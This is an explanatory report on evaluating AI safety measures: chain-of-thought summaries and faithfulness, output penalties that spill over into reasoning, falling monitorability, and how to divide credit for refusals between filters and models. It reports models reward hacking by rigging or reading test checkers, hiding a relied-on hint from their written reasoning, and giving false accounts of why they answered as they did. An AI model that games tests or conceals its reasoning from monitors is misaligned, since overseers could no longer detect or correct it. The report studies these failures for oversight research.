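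Researchers have published much less evidence on the summary gap than on the faithfulness gap. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking, but this is a claim about quality, not a measurement. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compares displayed summaries with hidden reasoning. It also includes examples of hidden reasoning that was illegible or not in English, which a fluent English summary would conceal.

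Researchers could directly test what a summary preserves by using an open model such as gpt-oss. They could list the topics in each full trace, have another model summarise it, and count how many of those topics appear in the summary and how many new ones it adds. The result would apply to that summariser, but not necessarily to a commercial one.

### Topics that appear and topics that don't

A reader could use the two counts from such a test to judge how far to trust a mention or an omission. Suppose 300 of 1,000 chains of thought consider whether a request is dangerous, and the summariser mentions this in 40% of those cases and wrongly adds it in 1% of the others.

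| | Danger in the summary | Danger not in the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought considers danger | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Chain of thought doesn't | 7 | 693 | 700 |

When the summary mentions danger, the chance that the chain of thought considered it rises from 30% to 94%, but when the summary doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to 21%. A short summary has to leave out most of a long chain, so we would expect it to omit most topics whether or not the model considered them.

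A mention in the summary is weaker evidence the more often the summariser adds things that weren't in the reasoning. If it added a mention of danger to 10% of the summaries of reasoning that had none, a mention would raise the chance that the reasoning included danger to only 63%. The summariser is most likely to add remarks that suit almost any answer, such as wanting to be clear and helpful. An odd or specific detail that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer is better evidence, because the summariser is less likely to have added it.

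A summary's omissions are weakest as evidence on the topics that safety researchers care about most. If the summariser blocks all harmful content, the absence of such content from a summary doesn't change the probability that the reasoning contained it. Blocked answers pose the same problem, since they are also missing because of what they contain.

Models often state their misbehaviour openly in their full chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and finds that models become easier to monitor as their chains of thought get longer. Developers who can read the full text benefit from the extra length, but outsiders who see only a summary might not, because a summary of the same size leaves out more of a longer chain.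 A summary could also turn "Let's hack the tests" into "I considered another way to pass the tests", which is accurate enough but wouldn't alarm a reader.

### Does the chain of thought drive the answer?

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the faithfulness gap in terms of how information gets from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, it passes through the chain of thought. In unfaithful reasoning, it can also bypass the chain, which may then look plausible and agree with the answer without having produced it.

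Researchers can test whether the chain of thought affects a model's output by altering the chain and keeping the prompt fixed. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with three open models. They wrote 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, each with one item that the models almost always included. At the start of the model's reasoning, they inserted a one-sentence instruction to leave that item out, then let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself.

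Some of the inserted reasons for leaving out an item were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The team generated 100 answers for each combination of request, model and condition, or 45,000 in all. It then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned the missing item, and another model judged whether the reply acknowledged the inserted reason.

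| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the item, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Included it, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Included it, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Acknowledged the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Acknowledged the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows are strong evidence that text in the chain of thought can change an answer, but not that it usually does, because a direct instruction to omit Einstein is unlike most of what a model writes there.

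The last two rows are less certain because Hao and colleagues describe the follow-up question inconsistently. In one place they say they asked it only when a model had dropped the item, and in another they say they asked it for all 30,000 altered samples. If they asked it for all of them, DeepSeek-R1 had nothing to acknowledge in the 43.6% of plausible cases where it kept the item, and its acknowledgment rate among the changed answers could be as high as 63%. For extreme reasons, the rate would barely change, rising to 7% at most.

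Hao and colleagues write that the models "conceal" the influence, and report that activation patterns linked to sycophancy and deception were strong while the models gave false explanations. As with other probes, those patterns may reflect something that merely accompanies deception. A model that wrote the most plausible-sounding reason for leaving out Einstein would produce much the same replies without intending to hide anything.

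On easy tasks, individual steps may matter very little. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the sentiment of 100 short texts and found that 14.1% of the reasoning was necessary by its measure. When prompted to explain why each step was needed, the model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but necessity rose only to 15.4%. A summary of the longer version would look more thoughtful, even though the answer depended on the steps almost no more than before. The paper concludes that prompting can't create faithfulness, but two alternative prompts on one simple task are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The other prompt raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, although accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

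Hard problems are different because they can need more computation than a model does for one token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a transformer, the standard design for language models, goes through a fixed number of processing stages for each token. If it writes intermediate results and reads them back, it can take as many steps as the problem needs.

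The model therefore needs the written steps, but they may still be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied models with swapped traces on grade-school maths and found that their answer accuracy collapsed only once the problems got large. The paper describes this as consistent with the view that long problems require a written trace, but warns that a monitor reading a necessary trace can still see the wrong derivation. We can conclude from a worked calculation that the model used the text, but we still have to check whether the written method produced the answer.

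A chain of thought can also be faithful without being useful to a reader, or the reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three open reasoning models on two tasks. In the task on security vulnerabilities, probes and changes to the activations gave evidence that the models represented relevant information and were influenced by it. Yet a monitor that had the correct answers did no better on new cases than always guessing the most common class. In the other task, where the prompt contained a hint from an authority, a monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

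So a monitor can be useful even if no one has established how the model computes its answer. The rates don't carry over well between settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and chain of thought. An open model's good score on arithmetic is therefore weak support for trusting a commercial model's summary of its reasoning about a medical question.

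### Asking the model why

Users who can't see the chain of thought can still ask for an explanation, and Anthropic's classifiers allow questions like "why did you do that?" But the reply is a new answer, and the model may no longer have the reasoning it is explaining. OpenAI's models discard their reasoning tokens after each turn, according to *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, and older Claude models lose theirs when the user sends the next message. These models have to reconstruct their reasons from the visible conversation, much as an outside reader would.

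Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, so they can refer back to it, but having the text available doesn't ensure an accurate explanation. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, one reply described an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private thinking, so the inserted text was evidently available in at least that case. Most replies to extreme insertions still gave some other reason. A summary of the original chain of thought is usually better evidence than the model's own explanation, because the summariser had the text and was asked to condense it.

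## What happens to the reasoning when a model is trained against an output filter?

A filter that only screens finished answers doesn't change the model that writes them. If the developer also trains that model on the filter's decisions, its weights change, and turning off the filter no longer restores the model's original answers. This training can also change the model's chain of thought, even when the filter checks only the answers.

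### Fine-tuning on the answers that passed

The simplest way to train on verdicts is to collect the answers that passed and fine-tune the first model on them. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example texts, and the best possible fit is a model that writes each text exactly as often as it appears among the examples. A perfectly fitted model would therefore reproduce the filtered distribution:

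P_new(*y* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) × *a*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*

where *a* is again the chance that the filter passes the answer, and *Z* is the overall pass rate.

In the earlier invented example, 4% of the first model's answers were prohibited, but only 0.42% of the answers that passed the filter were. Suppose all the answers responded to the same prompt. A model fine-tuned to fit the passing answers perfectly would write prohibited answers 0.42% of the time with no filter running. A second round of filtering and fine-tuning would reduce that to about 0.04%.

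The filter would then seem to perform worse, although its error rates would be the same. After the first round, it would block 137 answers in 10,000 instead of 456, and only 28% of the blocked answers would be prohibited, down from 79%. The model would now write few prohibited answers, so most of the blocks would be mistakes.

The model also learns the filter's mistakes. If the filter always blocks a harmless explanation of how bleach works, the explanation never appears in the training examples, and a model that fits them perfectly never writes it. The developer would need a copy of the old weights to recover it.

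If the examples include the chain of thought, training makes lines of reasoning more or less common depending on how often their answers pass. If one line of reasoning's answers pass half as often as another's, its frequency relative to the other halves. But a filter that checks only the answer's text doesn't change the proportions among chains that lead to the same answer. If the model fit the filtered examples perfectly, an answer would therefore reveal as much about its reasoning as it did before training. Real training never fits perfectly. The examples are limited and the model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so a habit learned from answers can turn up in the reasoning too.

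### OpenAI's experiment with penalising thoughts

Developers can also use the filter's verdicts as a reward in *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Fine-tuning on answers that passed the filter mostly preserves their relative frequencies, whereas reinforcement learning keeps shifting the model toward the highest-scoring answers unless something keeps it close to its starting point.

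In 2025, OpenAI studied what happens when the grader reads the chain of thought. Its paper *CoT Monitoring* deals with *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. At the time, the only general remedy was for people to watch for it by hand. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a more advanced reasoning model during training. In one case, the model was supposed to write a complex function but made it return "true" after working out that the tests checked only whether the program finished. When the researchers penalised thoughts about such shortcuts, the model kept taking them but stopped mentioning them in its chain of thought.

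OpenAI therefore proposed penalising a model only for what a monitor finds in its output, without showing the monitor the chain of thought. In this report's terms, this is training against an output filter.

### How a score for the answer reaches the reasoning

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) showed that OpenAI's proposal doesn't fully protect the chain of thought. They call the effect *feedback spillover*, and the standard equation for reinforcement learning explains how it can happen.

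The model writes its reasoning *r* and then its answer *y*. The probability of both together is

π(*r*, *y* | *x*) = π(*r* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The reward has two parts. *T* scores the task, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *S* is the filter's score, say −1 if it objects to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Neither depends directly on *r*. A basic *policy-gradient* method multiplies the total reward by the change in the weights that would make the text just written more likely:

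change in θ ∝ (*T* + *S*) × ∇ log π(*r*, *y* | *x*)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this equals

(*T* + *S*) × [∇ log π(*r* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*y* | *x*, *r*)]

When we multiply this out, the filter's score appears twice, once with the reasoning and once with the answer.

The term *S* × ∇ log π(*r* | *x*) makes a chain of thought more or less likely according to how the filter scored the answer that followed. Drori and colleagues call this effect *conditional feedback spillover*, and it occurs because later tokens depend on earlier ones. In an invented example, a model uses a leaked hint to answer quiz questions, and half of its chains mention the hint. The answer also mentions the hint 60% of the time after a chain that does, and 20% of the time after a chain that doesn't. If the filter scores only answers and subtracts 1 for each one that mentions the hint, the average score is −0.6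 after chains that mention it and −0.2 after the others. Training then favours chains that don't mention the hint.

If a single logit decides whether the chain mentions the hint, the average gradient on it is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.6 + 0.2), or −0.1. With a step size of 1, one update lowers the chance of a mention from 50% to 47.5%. Training keeps lowering this chance until the chains no longer mention the hint, or until the answers are equally likely to mention it whether or not the chain does. If writing about the hint raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points, the task reward would outweigh the penalty and training would favour the chains that mention it.

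The developer wants the other term, *S* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*, *r*), because it changes the answer. But it does so by changing θ, the weights that also produce the reasoning. A model that learns not to mention the hint in its answers may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning, an effect called *parametric feedback spillover*. The equation shows that this can happen but not how large the effect is, which depends on how the model generalises.

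Drori and colleagues derived a mitigation for each effect. For the parametric effect, *mind and face* uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so training the answer model can't alter the weights that produce the reasoning. For the conditional effect, *reward targeting* deletes the term *S* × ∇ log π(*r* | *x*), so the filter's score trains only the answer, while the task score still trains both. Used alone, each mitigation leaves the other effect in place.

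### The experiments

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) reports early results from training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on text puzzles. In one task, the model had to find the size of an island in a grid and submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the program's stored answer, so the program always rejected the true size. The model could pass only by reading the stored answer or altering the program.

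The team penalised the model for using the phrase "ground truth", the name of the stored answer, in its output. The phrase then almost disappeared from the chain of thought as well. The model still read the stored answer and solved the task as often as before. In a comment on the note, Tomek Korbak pointed out that penalising one phrase may simply make it less likely everywhere.

The team's other penalty is less open to this objection. It used GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether the output mentioned reading the program, however it was worded. The judge saw neither the commands nor the chain of thought. The team also used the judge to score the chain of thought for such mentions, but did not train on those scores. The average was about 0.13 after training with the penalty and 0.32 after training without it. The pass rate was 11 points lower with the penalty, at 82.6%. Because the model could pass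 only by cheating, these figures imply that the penalty reduced cheating by about an eighth and discussion of it in the reasoning by more than half. In a single run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%.

Rohin Shah, another commenter, listed several limits. The cheat probably takes little or no reasoning, there was only one task, the model had to cheat every time, and the team had designed the penalty to produce the effect. He also suggested that the lower pass rate might mean the penalty had reduced the bad behaviour, as intended. The penalty did reduce it somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the change in the reasoning.

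In the later paper, Drori and colleagues used three environments and averaged each result over ten runs. They applied the same check to the outputs and the chains of thought, but only the check on the outputs counted toward the reward.

| Task | Model | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the chain of thought | With both mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an answer through a terminal | Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or any talk of reading the checking program | Fewer mentions of reading the solution, though the model nearly always submitted it | No spillover, and the reward stayed high |
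| Factor the derivative of a polynomial | Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expanded derivative vanished | Most of it returned, at the same reward |
| Answer questions with a hint in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still took its answer from the hint | Mentions about as common as without the penalty, but the reward was close to zero |

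The hint experiment is the clearest evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out something the model relied on. The team chose the correct answers at random, so a model that kept getting them right must have used the hint. The mitigations also worked worst in this experiment. Each one alone kept mentions of the hint in the chain of thought but lowered the reward, and with both together the model almost never succeeded. The paper's abstract claims that monitorability and task performance improved over regular training, but only two of the three environments support this.

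The polynomial experiment is different because the penalised behaviour was writing out the expanded derivative. If the expansion is missing from the chain of thought, the model hasn't done it there. The prompt included examples of a method that doesn't need the expansion, but the model never used that method before training. Drori and colleagues accept that this is a change in the reasoning and not *obfuscation*, in which the behaviour continues but the monitor can't detect it. An output penalty can therefore change how a model works through a problem, or only what it writes about that work, and the flagged text disappears in both cases.

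Drori and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong evidence that output-based training generally causes spillover, because they tested only three purpose-built environments and models from one family with at most 14 billion parameters. Korbak expects the effect to shrink in larger models and in those with more reasoning training. The results also fit earlier findings that obfuscation tends not to appear when the model needs the chain of thought to do the task. In these experiments, the model mostly left out steps it didn't have to write down, though it sometimes wrote that it had used one method when it had clearly used another.

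### What developers let their graders see

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought during training. The hedge is reasonable, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally exposed chains of thought to graders.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training.

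OpenAI also found cases in which graders had access to a model's chain of thought, after building a system to detect them. It concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can work out what a model is doing, in this case from its chain of thought. The graders' access had made no measurable difference to the rewards, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed fairly constant.

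Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. If the model wrote that it wanted power in one in a thousand of those runs, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be 15 runs in every million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. With enough training, the model might stop writing such things without any change in the monitorability score. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed remarks of this kind.

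Redwood also thinks that spillover could plausibly matter more than these accidents. It thinks the same of fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, which OpenAI sometimes does. A new model fine-tuned this way might copy chains of thought that earlier training had distorted, even if no grader ever read the new model's own. An evaluator therefore also has to ask about the models that supplied the training data.

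### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale then in use, did not appear to meaningfully degrade monitorability. It later reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

Most of the decrease comes from shorter chains of thought, some of which are empty or nearly empty. Among chains of similar length, the gap mostly disappears when the chains are long, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought appeared independent of that opinion.

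Astra also scored much higher on *controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning and was still investigating why, but was quite confident that architectural changes weren't responsible.

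Spillover could explain a change during reinforcement learning, but these results don't distinguish it from other explanations. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards to a list of suspected threats to monitorability that already includes penalties on the chain of thought, accidental exposure to graders, reasoning that the model doesn't write out, and using one model for both the reasoning and the answer. To show that spillover contributed, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the penalties on its outputs, or with Drori and colleagues' mitigations.

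OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more without any chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to work without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at escaping such monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, as reported in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

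OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that developers should go further and train for it directly, by rewarding chains of thought that retain information about the output. In its tests, this improved predictions of safety-related behaviour on three benchmarks. OpenAI has tried to avoid putting training pressure on the chain of thought. This approach does apply pressure, but it rewards reasoning for being informative rather than for looking harmless. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a grader rewarded, as well as whether it read the chain of thought.

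### Reading a clean chain of thought

Suppose a model relies on a leaked hint in 10% of its runs, mentions the hint in 80% of those chains of thought, and never mentions it otherwise. If a chain doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the model used it falls from 10% to about 2%. The developer then trains the model against an output filter that penalises mentions of the hint, and afterwards only 1% of the chains mention it.

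Training may have reduced the use of the hint to 1.25% of runs and left the mention rate at 80%. If so, when a chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the model used it is about 0.25%. Or the model may still use the hint in 10% of runs but mention it in only a tenth of them. Then that probability is about 9%, and reading such a chain tells the evaluator almost nothing. The chains of thought can't show which of these happened, because both produce mentions in 1% of runs.

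To tell them apart, the evaluator needs tasks where something other than the chain of thought shows whether the model used the hint, such as the questions with random answers in Drori and colleagues' experiment. An outside evaluator who can read full chains of thought could run such a test on the released model. To learn whether the output penalty caused a low mention rate, the evaluator would also need a version of the model from before the penalty, which usually only the developer has.

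## How can an evaluator who runs both components divide the credit?

An evaluator who runs both the first model and the filter can record which one wrote each refusal. To measure how much harm each one prevents, the evaluator has to run the system without it. The two methods can give very different results. A filter may write most of a system's refusals but prevent almost no harm, because the first model would have refused the same requests.

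### What to record and what to switch off

A log of visible answers isn't enough. For each request, the evaluator should also save the raw answer, the filter's verdict and score, and the exact text that the filter read. The evaluator can then count the blocks and the model's own refusals separately and work out the filter's share:

filter's share = blocks / (blocks + visible refusals written by the first model)

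Next, the evaluator can run the same requests with one component missing. A filter and a model's safety training give four configurations: neither, the filter alone, the training alone, and both. Turning off the filter is usually easy. Testing without the safety training requires a copy of the model from before that training, which outsiders rarely have. With an open model, an evaluator could use the published base version, but it also lacks the training that taught the model to follow instructions, so the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of safety training.

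When an output filter blocks an answer, the evaluator can still read the raw answer. If the filter normally stops answers partway, the evaluator can let the model finish and apply the verdict afterwards. An input filter blocks the prompt before the model answers, so the evaluator can't tell from the log whether the model would have refused it. The evaluator can find out by sending the blocked prompts straight to the model. One run may not be enough, since a model might refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

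Someone who calls a model through a company's API may not be running all the components. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, Anthropic's filter returned empty responses to 82–93% of one group of prompts, whichever defence the team was testing. Their scoring counted empty responses as refusals, so they left these results out of part of their analysis. For the experiments that divided refusals between filter and model, they ran open models on their own servers.

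### One filter with three different shares

In those experiments, from August 2026, the team placed WildGuard, an input filter that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent 100 harmful requests in each setting.

Each request that WildGuard blocks gets a fixed refusal sentence, so no request can produce both a block and a refusal by the model. The team counted a response as a block only if it matched the fixed sentence exactly, because a looser match would have counted some of the model's own refusals as blocks. Another language model judged which of the remaining responses were refusals, and judging those responses a second time changed the counts by no more than one point.

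| What the filter read | Blocks | Refusals by the first model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Every setting used the same filter, models and set of harmful requests. An attacker can create either of the first two settings in a real product. In the third, the test software gave WildGuard the undisguised request from the benchmark's records. That can't happen in a real product, because a deployed filter gets only what the attacker sends.

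Evaluators can make this mistake without noticing. The reference software that Zhang and colleagues worked from uses a single prompt field for every stage of a defence, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark contains. They found similar design weaknesses in other test software, but no other published result that this had inflated. If the log includes the text the filter read, anyone can check for the problem later.

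The team thought of this way of counting only after collecting the data, so the pattern they found could have arisen by chance. To check, they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 sets of results they hadn't yet examined, and the predictions held. When they collected the data again, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the disguised requests, while the models refused 33 to 45. Of the plain requests, WildGuard again blocked 98 and the models refused 1.

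Counting the filter's and the model's refusals separately can also distinguish two systems that look similarly safe. When the requests were in images, InternVL3 with a filter that reads images returned 100 refusals, and InternVL3 with WildGuard returned 91. The image-reading filter wrote 99 of the 100, while WildGuard wrote none of the 91.

### How much harm the filter prevented

Zhang and colleagues point out that the filter's share shows which component produced the refusals, not how much harm the refusals prevented. Their results for plainly worded text requests show how much these two measures can differ. Llama Guard 3 is another text-only filter. The last two columns give harmful answers per 100 requests.

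| Filter | First model | Blocks | Filter's share | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | InternVL3 | 100 | 100% | 5 | 0 |
| WildGuard | Pixtral | 100 | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | InternVL3 | 81 | 84% | 5 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Pixtral | 81 | 89% | 45 | 9 |

When WildGuard screened requests to InternVL3 and Pixtral, it produced every refusal for both models, but it prevented nine times as many harmful answers with Pixtral as with InternVL3. Without a filter, InternVL3 refused 96 of these requests and Pixtral refused 14. Most of WildGuard's blocks for InternVL3 therefore replaced refusals that the model would have produced anyway. Llama Guard produced 84% of the refusals when it screened requests to InternVL3, but it did not measurably change the number of harmful answers.

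The same thing happened with the disguised requests. In one of the four combinations of model and disguise, WildGuard blocked 28 requests and harmful answers fell from 57 to 48. If the answers to the other requests stayed the same, only 9 of the 28 blocked requests would have led to a harmful answer. Across the four combinations, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests and harmful answers fell by 9 to 20. When the test software mistakenly gave WildGuard the plain requests, harmful answers fell by 38 to 59, so the mistake exaggerated the benefit as well as the share.

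A defence can also prevent harm without writing any refusals. SemanticSmooth, which picks one of several answers to paraphrased prompts, cut the number of harmful answers from 57 to 2 in a test of one model with one type of disguised prompt. It has no fixed refusal sentence to count, so an evaluator can measure its effect only by comparing results with and without it.

Such comparisons need enough requests to distinguish real differences from the variation between identical runs. Zhang and colleagues always had the models pick the most probable token, which should make their answers repeatable. Yet when the same 100 requests were run twice on the same hosted model, the number of answers judged harmful typically changed by 2 and sometimes by as much as 7. In one case, 28 of the 100 verdicts changed. Even when one model gave identical answers both times, the judge changed its verdict on 3 to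 7 of them.

The fall from 57 to 48 was not statistically significant. The team used a *paired test*, which compares the two outcomes for each request and uses only the requests whose outcome changed. The test is more sensitive than comparing totals because some requests are much harder to refuse than others, but a difference of a few points in 100 requests can still be due to chance.

Refusal counts can also vary when a model receives the same requests. InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 image requests with no filter and 91 behind each of the text-only filters. Those filters had passed every request on unchanged, so they can't have caused the 16 extra refusals. An evaluator who subtracted one count from the other would have credited the filters with all 16.

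### Dividing the credit for 100 requests

An invented example with an output filter shows how the different measures relate. An evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to all four configurations and counts the harmful answers that reach the user:

| | No safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 30 |
| With filter | 20 | 5 |

When both components run, the user sees 95 refusals. The first model wrote 60 of them and the filter wrote 35, so the filter's share is 37%. Of the filter's 35 blocks, 25 stopped harmful answers. The other 10 replaced refusals the model had already written, perhaps because they repeated dangerous details from the request.

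The *marginal contribution* of a component is the change in outcomes when we add it and keep the other one fixed. Adding the filter to the trained model cuts the number of harmful answers from 30 to 5, a contribution of 25. Adding the training to a system that already has the filter cuts the number from 20 to 5, a contribution of 15.

These two contributions add up to 40, but the components together prevent 95 harmful answers. Either component alone would prevent the other 55, so they count towards neither marginal contribution. Measuring each component on its own counts these 55 twice. The filter alone prevents 80 harmful answers and the training alone prevents 70, which adds up to 150.

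The *Shapley value* divides the total without leaving anything out or counting it twice. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. We add the components one at a time, note how much each one improves the result, and average over every possible order. With two components, there are only two orders:

filter: ½ × (100 − 20) + ½ × (30 − 5) = **52.5**

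training: ½ × (100 − 30) + ½ × (20 − 5) = **42.5**

The two values add up to 95. Each component gets full credit for the requests that only it can stop (25 for the filter and 15 for the training) and half credit for the 55 that either could stop.

The 55 is an exact count of the requests that either component could stop only if the filter catches the same harmful answers with or without the training. Training might make the model's remaining harmful answers vaguer and harder to catch. The count would then be inexact, but the Shapley values could still be calculated from the four totals.

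Shapley's method is mathematically well justified because it is the only rule that divides the whole total, gives equal credit to components with equal effects, gives no credit to a component that never changes anything, and gives consistent results when we add two outcomes together. But the half-and-half split of the 55 comes from those requirements, not from anything the evaluator observed. The calculation also depends on the configuration with neither component, which a company might never consider releasing. With three components, such as an input filter, safety training and an output filter, the evaluator has to average six orders and test eight configurations.

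A company deciding whether to keep the filter doesn't need the Shapley value. It needs the marginal contribution, and the other measures are useful for other questions:

| Measure | Result for the filter | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's share | 37% | Who wrote the refusals that users see? |
| Marginal contribution | 25 | How many more harmful answers would users get if we removed the filter? |
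| Effect without training | 80 | How many would the filter prevent if the first model never refused? |
| Shapley value | 52.5 | How much of the total reduction should we credit to the filter if neither component comes first? |

The filter's effect without the model's training matters if attackers might find a way around that training. A filter that adds little on top of the training could still be a valuable backup, although its effect without the training would overestimate its value if the same attack also got past the filter.

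The share is useful for someone studying the first model's reasoning, since the model wrote only 60 of the 95 visible refusals. But it depends heavily on where the filter sits. Suppose we replace the output filter with an input filter that gives the same four totals. The input filter reads only the prompts, so it blocks the same 80 whether or not the model behind it has safety training. It now writes 80 of the 95 visible refusals, or 84%, but its marginal contribution is still 25 and its Shapley value is still 52.5.

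### The Jev study and refusals of harmless requests

An evaluator also has to measure what a filter does to harmless requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev as a filter, using the probability it returns for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They ran the test in November with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 720 prompts that benchmarks label harmful and 250 safe prompts that often contain alarming words, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo.

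They first collected the model's unfiltered answers to all 970 prompts, then worked out what each filter setup would have done with the stored answers. This is valid because a filter doesn't change the model's answer to a prompt that it passes. Collecting the answers first also gave them a raw answer for every prompt that the input filter would have blocked.

Without the filter, the model refused 3 of the 250 safe prompts. With an input filter that blocked any prompt to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.5, the system refused 27. The filter blocked 24 prompts, all of which the model had answered without it, and the model itself refused the other 3. The filter's marginal contribution was therefore 24 refusals, or 89% of the system's refusals.

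The software identified refusals by looking for any of 14 phrases. One of the model's 3 responses that it flagged was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties. Someone who counts refusals this way should read at least a sample of them, particularly when there are so few.

On the harmful prompts, the filter reduced the number of answers from 527 to 17. It blocked 698 prompts and produced 99% of the refusals. Comparing the results with and without the filter shows that the model alone answered 510 of the blocked prompts and refused the other 188.

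We can use these counts to estimate Shapley values without retraining the model. An input filter blocks the same prompts whichever model is behind it, so with a model that never refused, the system would have answered the 22 prompts that the filter passed. The system would therefore give 720 answers with neither component, 22 with the filter alone, 527 with the model's refusals alone, and 17 with both. The Shapley values are 604 fewer answers for the filter and 99 fewer for the model's refusals.

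Without the filter, the model refused 193 harmful prompts. The marginal contribution of its refusals is only 5, because the filter had already blocked most of the prompts the model would have refused. The marginal figure alone would therefore greatly understate how often the model refuses harmful prompts.

All these figures for harmful prompts count answers whether or not they were harmful. One of the researchers read a random 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found 6 were safe. The true proportion of safe answers could plausibly be from about 7% to 29%. The 510 answers the filter prevented therefore include some that would have done no harm.

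Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a version that blocked only prompts with a score of at least 0.9. For prompts with scores from 0.3 up to that limit, the model wrote an answer and Jev then checked it, without seeing the prompt. This output check read 79 answers and blocked 13. Using the stored answers, they could remove the check and keep everything else the same:

| | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
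|---|---|---|
| Without the output check | 47 | 4 |
| With the output check | 40 | 10 |

Adding the output check led to 7 fewer answers to harmful prompts and 6 more refusals of safe ones. Because an output filter leaves the raw answers intact, one of the researchers could read all 13 blocked answers and found that 7 were harmful and 6 were not. An evaluator with only the verdicts would have needed to know the filter's error rates to estimate this split.

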